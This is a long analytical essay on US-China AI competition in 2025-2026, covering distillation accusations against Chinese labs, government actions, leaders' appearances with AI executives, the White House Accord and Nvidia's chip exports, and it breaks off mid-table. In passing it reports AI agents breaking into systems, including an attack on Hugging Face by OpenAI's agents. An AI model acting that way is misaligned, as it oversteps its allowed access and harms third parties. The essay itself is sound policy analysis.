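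The dispute is about permission. American laboratories' terms of use forbid customers to copy a leading model by distillation, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. But breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* states that distillation is not illegal, and Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that American export controls did not cover it.

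### What the companies reported

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model. In February 2026 it told the House committee on China that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). Lawfare noted that Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model that month.

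Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter dated 10 June, it accused the technology group Alibaba of a larger campaign, which ran from 22 April to 5 June through almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic sent the letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext (2026).

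| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's stated grounds for blaming it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Operators affiliated with the company and its Qwen laboratory |

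DeepSeek, the company Americans worried about most, accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges in the February post, but even a small number can be useful, depending on what the developer asks for. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind completed answers, which is valuable training material. It also asked Claude for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

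The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which an ordinary heavy user could match. Anthropic therefore looked for hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same prompt. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Outsiders could not check these figures. Anthropic published no logs or account records, and the one prompt in its post is an approximation. It named the laboratories with "high confidence" and said that industry partners had seen the same activity in some cases. The totals are less certain than the names because the laboratories bought access from resellers. One network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers, so Anthropic had to judge which requests belonged to a campaign. Some of the requests it counted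 may have come from engineers using Claude for everyday programming.

Reuters made the best independent check in November, reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It found that Chinese companies and universities widely used American models to produce training data, and that some companies had built software to automate the work. These findings make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they do not confirm the number of fake accounts or show how much Claude's answers contributed to any leading Chinese model.

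### From company complaint to government charge

The US government took up the accusation in April, three weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum to federal agencies that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He did not publish the information. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent Beijing a formal message.

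The main steps differed in their legal force and their targets:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis or force | Companies named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Policy instruction to agencies, with no penalties | None, only entities "principally based in China" |
| 24 April | State Department warnings | Diplomatic message | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax |
| 8 September | Advisory AA26-251A by the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Advice to American companies, with no penalties | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai |
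| 19 October | State Department sanctions | Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, MiraclePlus and three affiliates |

Congress was also considering a bill, H.R. 8283, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 22 April. It would require the government to identify companies that extract American models, publish a list of them and consider trade restrictions. It would allow, but not require, the president to impose financial sanctions. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours penalties, argues that this discretion gives Washington something to bargain with.

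The memorandum does not settle whether the government had its own evidence. American intelligence agencies may well have had some, but Just Security observed that public debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. Anthropic then used the memorandum to support its own case. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, the company complained that Alibaba had carried on after the White House warning. It also asked Congress to help American laboratories share information, close loopholes in the chip controls and penalise the Chinese laboratories responsible.

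The Pentagon had added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, two days before the date of Anthropic's letter, in a separate measure that Alibaba challenged in court. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting for covert distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property.

The September advisory made the most direct link to the Chinese state. It described the companies as having acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). On the four-step scale, this would make the conduct state-tolerated if Beijing could have stopped it. CyberScoop's summary went further, reporting that the scale of the campaigns showed that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy. But the sentence it quoted from the advisory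 was about the companies' strategy.

### How much Chinese progress it explains

Anthropic wrote that the three laboratories' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on American models. The agencies said that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Neither published a measurement of this dependence, such as a comparison of a Chinese model trained with and without American models' answers. Even Just Security's article acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory.

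The White House memorandum itself contains a reason for doubt. In it, Kratsios says that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. Reuters likewise reported that distillation can transfer selected skills to smaller systems but cannot remove the need for advanced computing power. Moonshot said the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the model's design, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

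In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution distinguished two stages of training. Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities and uses enormous computing power. Post-training improves particular skills, and another model's answers help most at this stage. Chan expected action against distillation to slow intermediate releases, and limits on computing power to hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

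Events in late November fit his account. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, missed the expected November date for its GLM-5.5 model, and a source told Reuters that new American limits on overseas data centres could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. Both sources are unnamed, and companies under pressure may exaggerate the effect of the controls. But if these companies relied mainly on copying, losing computing power would matter less.

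How much distillation contributed to Chinese progress matters because Anthropic used distillation to defend the chip controls. Critics had cited that progress as proof that the controls did not work, and Anthropic answered that much of it came from copying, which itself takes advanced chips. This may be true, but until somebody measures the contribution of distillation, supporters of the controls can explain away almost any Chinese success.

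### The Chinese replies

Chinese commentators first accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. ChinaTalk quotes a Guancha column arguing that the company had trained its models on internet data collected without permission and was now calling the same kind of conduct an attack. The argument has some force. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) reports that music publishers were suing Anthropic for allegedly training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. Anthropic says the training was fair use. But even if Anthropic did wrong, that does not show that the Chinese labs are innocent.

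The same column complained that, by tracing requests to individual researchers, Anthropic had shown how closely it could monitor its customers. It presented this as a good advertisement for open-weight models, whose users need not send their requests to the developer. The complaint is awkward for the defence because it assumes that Anthropic can trace users as accurately as the company claimed.

The technology site 36Kr called Anthropic's February post a lobbying document, timed to use the Chinese threat to win the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon. The site's main evidence is that the dates coincided. But Anthropic had restricted Chinese-owned customers five months earlier, did not mention the Pentagon in the post, and repeated the accusation in June and September, long after the contract talks ended. The post was still lobbying, since it argued openly for chip controls, but the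 contract dispute is a weak explanation for it.

In April the Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the White House's accusation as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer on 9 September, the day after the advisory. Its spokesperson said that distillation was a neutral method and that American companies also "extensively distill Chinese models", according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The two practices are not quite equivalent, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their models under licences that give others wide permission to use them, whereas Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies and says they used false accounts.

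The ministry next criticized the refusal itself, saying that some American companies were abusing their competitive advantage by putting broad geographical restrictions and "other unfair terms" in their user agreements, and that the advisory appeared to endorse those terms. On this view, the American companies' ban on distillation is an unfair trade practice.

A company can normally choose its customers. The ministry's argument would be stronger if one firm controlled the market, but several American companies sell comparable models and Chinese companies offer cheaper ones. The ministry has a better case when several leading American suppliers exclude the same country and their government treats attempts to get around the exclusion as a security threat. Even then, a right to buy access to a model would not automatically include a right to use it to train a competitor.

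### Sanctions over a different kind of copying

In October, China protested against measures that Washington had not based on distillation. One was the Homeland Security ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies, which was based on access to data. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) nevertheless presented the ban alongside the American companies' complaints about distillation, which shows how easily the two issues are conflated.

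The other measure was the sanctions the State Department imposed on 19 October over the theft of Google's trade secrets. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had taken more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets and founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The department also sanctioned the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three affiliates for giving Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denied investing in the company and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

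The law covers significant theft of American trade secrets. Once the government names a foreign entity in its report to Congress, the president must impose at least five penalties from a list that includes blocking the entity's property, according to the text published by GovInfo. The law is not specific to China. The State Department had first used it in February against a Russian broker, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

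A jury convicted Ding of theft and economic espionage in January, but the judge later acquitted him of espionage. Prosecutors had not shown enough evidence that he intended to benefit the Chinese government, according to 72news.ru's *США ввели санкции против пяти китайских компаний из-за кражи секретов Google* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The Justice Department is appealing. The acquittal did not prevent the sanctions, since the theft convictions stood, but it is a reason not to assume that a Chinese engineer who steals for his own company is working for Beijing.

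The State Department's case was about five companies, but China's commerce ministry responded by defending the country's whole AI industry. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that China's achievements in AI had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'".

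### How the dispute became national

Each government adopted its own companies' position. Anthropic drew its conclusion from records it held. The White House then issued a similar conclusion without showing its evidence, and diplomats repeated it abroad. A foreign official who heard from both the company and the government might count them as two independent sources, although the public cannot tell whether the government added any evidence. Anthropic made this double counting more likely by using the White House memorandum in its case against Alibaba.

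The Chinese ministry largely argued in place of the companies. Alibaba declined to comment on Anthropic's letter, and four of the companies accused in September did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The companies could have said what data they trained on or whether their staff had used the accounts. The ministry's general defense of distillation did not answer those questions, and it gave American readers another reason to see the companies as part of the state.

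Chinese readers could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the agencies were serving Anthropic, as the ministry implied when it accused Washington of tying "the interests of individual companies and capital to national security". But when the White House took up the copying accusation in April, the administration had already blacklisted Anthropic and was fighting it in court. Officials who already wanted to protect the American lead in AI had their own reason to adopt the accusation.

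The evidence ties Beijing more closely to some acts than to others. The documents Reuters reviewed show that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but a company can follow that advice by distilling its own or other Chinese models. Nothing public shows that officials ordered anyone to open fraudulent accounts. Beijing knew of the allegations after the American message in April, so any campaigns that continued after that would be better evidence of toleration than those Anthropic described in February.

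Chinese officials were more flexible in private. An American official told Reuters that when the US Commerce Department raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. The official said they made no concrete commitments. H.R. 8283 could provide firmer evidence for such talks, because it would require the US government to assess how the extraction worked and whether any foreign government had materially helped.

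## Heads of government beside AI company leaders

In the distillation dispute, outsiders had to work out how closely each government was working with its companies. At other times, a president or party leader appears in public beside the executives. A rival government must then decide whether the company's plans have become national policy or whether the leader only wanted good publicity.

A head of government's appearance beside AI company leaders reveals little about the state's intentions, since almost any government would be glad to share a stage with successful companies. The appearance matters more for its effect on observers, who take the company's next statement more seriously after seeing them together.

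### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. According to SoftBank Group's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the new company intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States, starting immediately with $100 billion.

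The announcement included no federal money. Fortune (2025) listed the first shareholders as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, and SoftBank took financial responsibility. The White House nevertheless called the project a "$500 BILLION American AI investment" in a post that AIN's *OpenAI, SoftBank, and Oracle launch Stargate* (2025) quotes. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project*, the companies likewise promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and protect the national security of America and its allies.

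Construction of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024, and the press had used the name Stargate that year for a supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning. Trump therefore did not commission the project, although he offered to use emergency powers to help it get electricity.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was among the foreign leaders who read the Stargate announcement as a national act. Three weeks later he described €109 billion of new investment in France as his country's equivalent of what the United States had announced. China's response is harder to read. Within days of the White House event, the state-owned Bank of China promised at least a trillion yuan of finance for the AI industry over five years. The bank is unlikely to have prepared such a plan in less than a week, so it may not have been a reply, despite the timing.

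### Xi's guests in February 2025

On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping chaired a symposium for private entrepreneurs in Beijing, the first of its kind since 2018. The guests included Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Pony Ma of Tencent, Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. Xi told them that the Party's basic policy towards private business would not change and that it was time for them to show what they could do, but he did not commit any money.

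Foreign investors and journalists paid most attention to the guest list. They took Jack Ma's invitation as a sign that the long crackdown on technology companies was over, because he had largely withdrawn from public life after regulators stopped his company Ant Group from selling shares in 2020. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, was not among the guests shown, and Baidu's shares fell.

These investors treated the guest list as an index, but in Jervis's terms it was a signal, and one that was easy to send. The Party chose the guests and released the pictures, knowing that people would study both. The guests also included makers of animal feed and infant formula, so a rival could conclude that Xi wanted private companies to invest again, but not that he had given the AI companies a common task. Neither the invitation nor the premier's meeting with Liang the month before showed who decided what DeepSeek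 would build.

### Macron and Mistral

Macron promoted a single company more openly than either Trump or Xi did. In a television interview on the eve of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told viewers to download Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, instead of ChatGPT. The €109 billion he announced at the same time was to come from private and foreign investors, including the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian fund manager Brookfield. In June he appeared at a Paris technology fair with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Macron spoke of sovereignty, although the data centre the two companies were planning would use 18,000 chips from Nvidia, an American company.

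Other Europeans already had reason to separate his aims from Mistral's. In late 2023 France resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, arguing that Europe needed room to build its own models. Two months after negotiators settled the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also took a small stake in Mistral. Some members of the European Parliament complained that France's case for European independence had ended up benefiting a large American company.

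American officials in Paris were more concerned with Europe's rules than with Mistral. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States did not sign the summit's declaration. Macron's endorsement is good evidence that France wants a domestic supplier of AI, because he said so and staked his reputation on it. It is much weaker evidence that Mistral will put French policy ahead of a good partnership.

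### The executives on the Beijing trip

Trump landed in Beijing on 13 May 2026 with executives from 18 companies, listed in Khaleej Times' *Apple, Boeing, Citi, Tesla, Meta, Nvidia bosses join Trump's China trip* (2026). Most came from banks, aircraft makers, chip companies and other firms with business to settle in China. Elon Musk and Huang were both there. Trump added Huang during a stop in Alaska, according to The Indian Express' *Musk, Tim Cook, Kelly Ortberg and more* (2026). Meta sent Dina Powell McCormick. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the list.

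The delegation therefore had few people who could have discussed frontier models. Trump's stated purpose was to ask Xi to "open up" to American business, and the main AI interest on the plane was Nvidia's wish to sell its H200 chips. The same week, Anthropic published its paper, in which it asked Washington to tighten chip controls. A Chinese official would have concluded from the passenger list alone that Washington was about to relax the controls, and from Anthropic's paper alone that it was about to tighten them.

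Beijing does not seem to have taken Huang's presence as a concession. In September, looser chip controls were still one of Xi's main requests to Trump (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In November, as Musk and other executives prepared to travel to the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, an American official said, "We do not negotiate American export controls" (Stan, 2026, *China’s tech bosses and Musk head to Shenzhen for APEC CEO summit*). Huang was unlikely to join them because a House committee wanted to question him, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng.

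### A Chinese scholar reads a closed meeting

In August 2026 the White House held a closed meeting with AI companies about testing their models before release. Yao Xu of Fudan University, who had co-written the earlier critique of Amodei's June essay, used press reports of the meeting to work out where American policy was going. She was writing for the general public in a Shanghai evening newspaper.

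The voluntary testing order that Trump signed in June let developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, but it did not make clear whether this included open-weight models. Yao (2026), in *The White House Convenes the AI Companies*, concluded from reports of the 4 August meeting that testing would mostly cover closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. She explained that testing a closed model first is practical because one company controls its release, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. She also pointed to the companies' different interests, with Anthropic hoping to use its safety work to protect a closed business and Nvidia gaining from open models because their users buy chips. American fears of Chinese models gave the White House a further reason not to burden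 open ones.

Yao predicted that the United States would not soon have a single regime for all AI models, and that its rules would keep emerging from bargains among officials, companies and others. The accord that Trump and six executives signed in late September fits her forecast.

Her method was better than the usual way of interpreting a leader's photograph with executives. She did not treat the companies as one bloc or the government as their spokesman, and she checked the meeting against a signed order and Trump's own remarks about Congress. Her account of the companies' motives is less reliable because it infers what they wanted from what would profit them.

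Outsiders may have little information about the meeting, even about who attended. Yao named OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia among those attending. The American blogger Alex Goryachev, who put the meetings on 3 and 4 August, named Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Nvidia. Both lists may be partial, but a reader would need to confirm that Nvidia attended before inferring the administration's sympathies from its presence.

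### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump gave a lunch for nearly 20 technology executives, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Huang. Others, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

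The one-page text calls for four layers of control at companies that train or deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from breaking into computer systems;
- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
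- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The government promised no money, and the companies will pay for their own controls.

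The accord is a weak signal from some signatories because it requires little new of them. Many developers already have internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes, and Anthropic had promised 17 days before the accord to admit outside evaluators. A company that had done less would have to do more to comply.

Existing law still applies to the signatories. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies and could in principle treat a false claim to have kept the accord as deception. The promise to set standards together also exposes the companies to lawsuits, and Trump's signature does not protect them. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

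Chinese state media coverage was restrained. The official news agency's report, *白宫与美AI巨头签协议 涉及内外部审查* (王 and 胡, 2026), was two short paragraphs without comment. The state broadcaster CCTV listed the four layers and cited American media as saying that the promises were voluntary and carried no penalties. Neither outlet presented the companies as agents of the state.

The sharper comment came from Hong Kong, where China Review News' *科技巨頭簽AI安全承諾 違規處罰機制空白*, drawing on the pro-Beijing newspaper Ta Kung Pao, described the change of name to "super intelligence" as an attempt to control how the world talks about the technology. That complaint was about an executive order Trump signed the same day, which is unambiguously an act of government.

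A month earlier, the Yuyuantantian article had demanded common safety and audit rules for American companies. The accord used the word "audit" but set no common rule. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *特朗普与美国科技巨头签署AI安全协议 不具法律约束力“自行监管*, Trump also said that day that he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi because it would hold American companies back. Because the president said this himself, a rival does not need to estimate how much to attribute it to the state.

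### What a joint appearance changes

An observer who sees a company's chief executive beside the president may raise the attribution weight for that company's acts. In the earlier illustrative calculation, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 more than doubles the effect of each act on the observer's belief about the government. The president then gets more of the blame and credit for what the company does.

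OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled in its March 2025 proposals to the administration, less than two months after Altman had stood beside Trump at the White House for the Stargate announcement. A Chinese official who had seen that announcement had more reason to read the phrase as an American position than if a less favoured company had written it. Trump has encouraged this kind of reading. Bloomberg, quoted by Goddard (2026) in *Trump Elevates Tech Titans at U.S.-China Summit*, observed that he had treated the executives at his September dinner for Xi almost "like an extension of his administration".

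But the same week showed why an observer should not apply the higher weight to every subject. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for shared international rules on AI. On the 24th Trump posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Altman was on the guest list for Trump's dinner with Xi that night. A Chinese diplomat who thought Altman spoke for the government would have misunderstood American policy on the main subject of the talks.

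These appearances should also carry less weight as time passes and when the two sides quarrel. Musk ran a government cost-cutting office for Trump, left in the spring of 2025, fought with him in public that summer and flew to Beijing on Trump's plane the following May. Amodei signed the accord in September, but in November the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Michael helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created five days after the signing.

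Leaders also have to answer for companies they have endorsed. The day after the Stargate announcement, Musk claimed that its backers did not have the money. The White House press secretary responded that Americans should take the word of Trump and the executives, which meant the president's office was vouching for the finances of SoftBank, one of the backers.

Responsibility for accidents has followed a similar path. Trump responded to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents with the accord, which he called "tremendous self-policing", leaving responsibility with the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. Self-policing may work at home, but the American proposal to notify China of AI incidents that affect national security would shift responsibility toward the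 government. Many such incidents would begin inside a private laboratory, and Chinese officials would ask the US government about them.

### Politics, fundraising and what followed

Sceptics see these events as domestic politics and fundraising. They think leaders want to be seen bringing in jobs and money, executives want investors and friendly regulators, and foreign ministries that look for strategy in the events are wasting their time. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) argued that OpenAI chose the second day of Trump's term for the political publicity. The record since then allows a partial test of the sceptics' view.

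| Occasion | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion of private money over four years | Planned sites worth over $400 billion by late 2025, with Abilene operating; an order speeding federal permits for data centres |
| Xi's symposium, February 2025 | Stable policy for private business | A law protecting private business, adopted in April 2025; Alibaba's plan to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years |
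| Macron and Mistral, 2025 | €109 billion of private and foreign money for AI in France | A Mistral funding round led by the Dutch company ASML; a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry |
| Executives in Beijing, May 2026 | Better access to the Chinese market | American officials still refusing to negotiate export controls in November |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Audits and board oversight | A task force and dates for compliance, but no law |

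Investors have put real money into Stargate, so it is more than publicity. Its Abilene campus led the $89.5 billion of data centres under construction in Texas in August 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. The plans are less certain. According to the Iranian news agency Mehr, Bloomberg reported in September that Oracle had sent a legal notice to protect itself from some payments if a large New Mexico site is delayed beyond 2028.

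Companies and their investors have largely handled the financing. Nvidia guaranteed part of the lease and power payments for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio. Earlier reports of a $250 billion guarantee had sent Nvidia's shares down 5 per cent, and Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, suspects that investors' resistance explains the smaller deal. Shareholders could restrain this part of the supposed national programme, whereas most of them could not restrain a missile programme. Stargate began as commercial on the four-step scale, but the government's help with permits moved it some way towards state-enabled.

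The sceptics are also partly right about Xi's symposium. Lawmakers were already working on the private business law when he met the entrepreneurs, so the meeting did not cause it. But the law shows that his assurance was more than publicity. In France, the armed forces' agreement with Mistral is better evidence of the state's intentions than the television advertisement, because it made the ministry a customer.

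The sceptical view best fits the Beijing trip, where leaders of companies that needed favours from China travelled with a president who wanted deals. It also explains much of the accord, since a one-page promise suited both Trump, who opposed new regulation, and the executives, who were under pressure over their agents' break-ins.

Voluntary promises can become rules. In July and September 2023, President Biden obtained safety commitments from many leading AI companies, and that October he signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so a foreign government that took the 2023 commitments for a lasting American position would have been wrong within 18 months.

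The accord could follow a similar path. Its text allows for turning the steps into law "over time", and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains several of the same requirements. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six companies agreed with officials on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The promise on board oversight is looser, since each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January.

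## Nvidia's chips for China

Beijing learned little about American chip policy from Jensen Huang's place on the president's plane in May 2026. Nvidia needs the US government's permission to sell China its stronger AI chips, so a sale or a refusal reflects an official decision, but those decisions are also hard to interpret. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington stopped the sales, restored them, asked for a share of the revenue, approved a much stronger chip and then tightened the rules again, and officials gave a different reason almost every time.

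### How the controls work

An export control requires a seller to obtain a licence before shipping certain goods to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, sets performance thresholds for AI chips. Exporting a chip above these thresholds to China requires a licence, which BIS normally refused until 2026. Companies need thousands of advanced chips to train and run the strongest AI models, so American officials hoped that restricting China's access to the chips would limit Chinese models and their military uses.

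A threshold encourages companies to design products just below it. Nvidia did not want to lose the Chinese market, which had provided a fifth to a quarter of its data-centre revenue. The rule of October 2022 applied only to chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the calculating speed of its best product, the H100, but exchanged data at less than half the speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the rule so that calculating speed alone could trigger it, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20.

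| Chip | Sales to China | Calculating speed compared with Nvidia's best American product | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 2023, until the October rule | Same as the H100 | Less than half the H100's speed in exchanging data between chips |
| H20 | From 2024 until April 2025; licences again from August 2025 | About 15% of the H100; about 7% of the Blackwell chips that followed | Slightly faster memory than the H100, which helps in running finished models |
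| H200 | Licences from December 2025; Nvidia had stopped shipping by November 2026 | About two-fifths of a Blackwell chip | An ordinary American product, not a weakened version |

These ratios come from Nvidia's published speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin family.

Nvidia designed the H20 and other weaker chips for commercial reasons. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the export-control threshold in a way that enabled Chinese AI, she would restrict it the next day. The US government tolerated the H20, and some officials resented it, so a Chinese official who read it as a conciliatory gesture from Washington would have been wrong.

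### The H20, stopped and restored

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The company said in a securities filing that the official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and it warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The next month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 to 50 per cent. Xi Jinping told the Politburo on 25 April that China had to become self-reliant in AI, including in high-end chips. This had been Party policy for years, but the US restriction gave its supporters a new argument.

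Huang met Trump on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences for the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the ban as a negotiating chip in the trade talks with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, and told CNBC the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He also said the aim was to sell the Chinese enough for their developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

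Beijing did not welcome the H20 back. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden ways to track or control it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and the regulator published no evidence. But the regulator had some reason for concern, because American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. In August the account Yuyuantantian called the H20 neither advanced nor safe, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, particularly for government work. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting.

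On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chips in China. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. He also called the H20 obsolete. Nvidia said it followed the government's rules, but later told investors that no published regulation required the payment. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

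H20 sales in the quarter came to only about $50 million because large orders never arrived, according to a summary of Nvidia's earnings call that November by VectorShift, a software company. The payment soon hardly mattered, since 15 per cent of those sales is about $7.5 million. Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia could not properly serve was worth about $50 billion a year.

### The H200 decision

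Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip more than six times as fast as the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 per cent of the sales. He presented the decision as good for American jobs and taxpayers, and said Xi had responded positively.

BIS wrote the decision into a rule that the government published on 15 January 2026. Officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

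- sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
- shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use at home;
- Chinese buyers had to screen how the chips would be used and by whom;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

The government collected its share as a tariff. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the chips, so Nvidia could import them into the United States, pay a 25 per cent tariff and send them on to China. This let the government charge an import duty instead of a legally doubtful export tax. The chips also passed through an American laboratory, which is unlikely to have reassured the Chinese regulator that had asked Nvidia about backdoors.

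Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang made a similar argument in April, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). He thought that if American companies left, Chinese chipmakers would get the customers and money to catch up. Amodei, by contrast, wanted tighter controls.

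Beijing never publicly refused the H200, but within days of Trump's announcement, White House AI adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. The numbers since then support his claim.

| Stage | H200s and similar chips |
|---|---|
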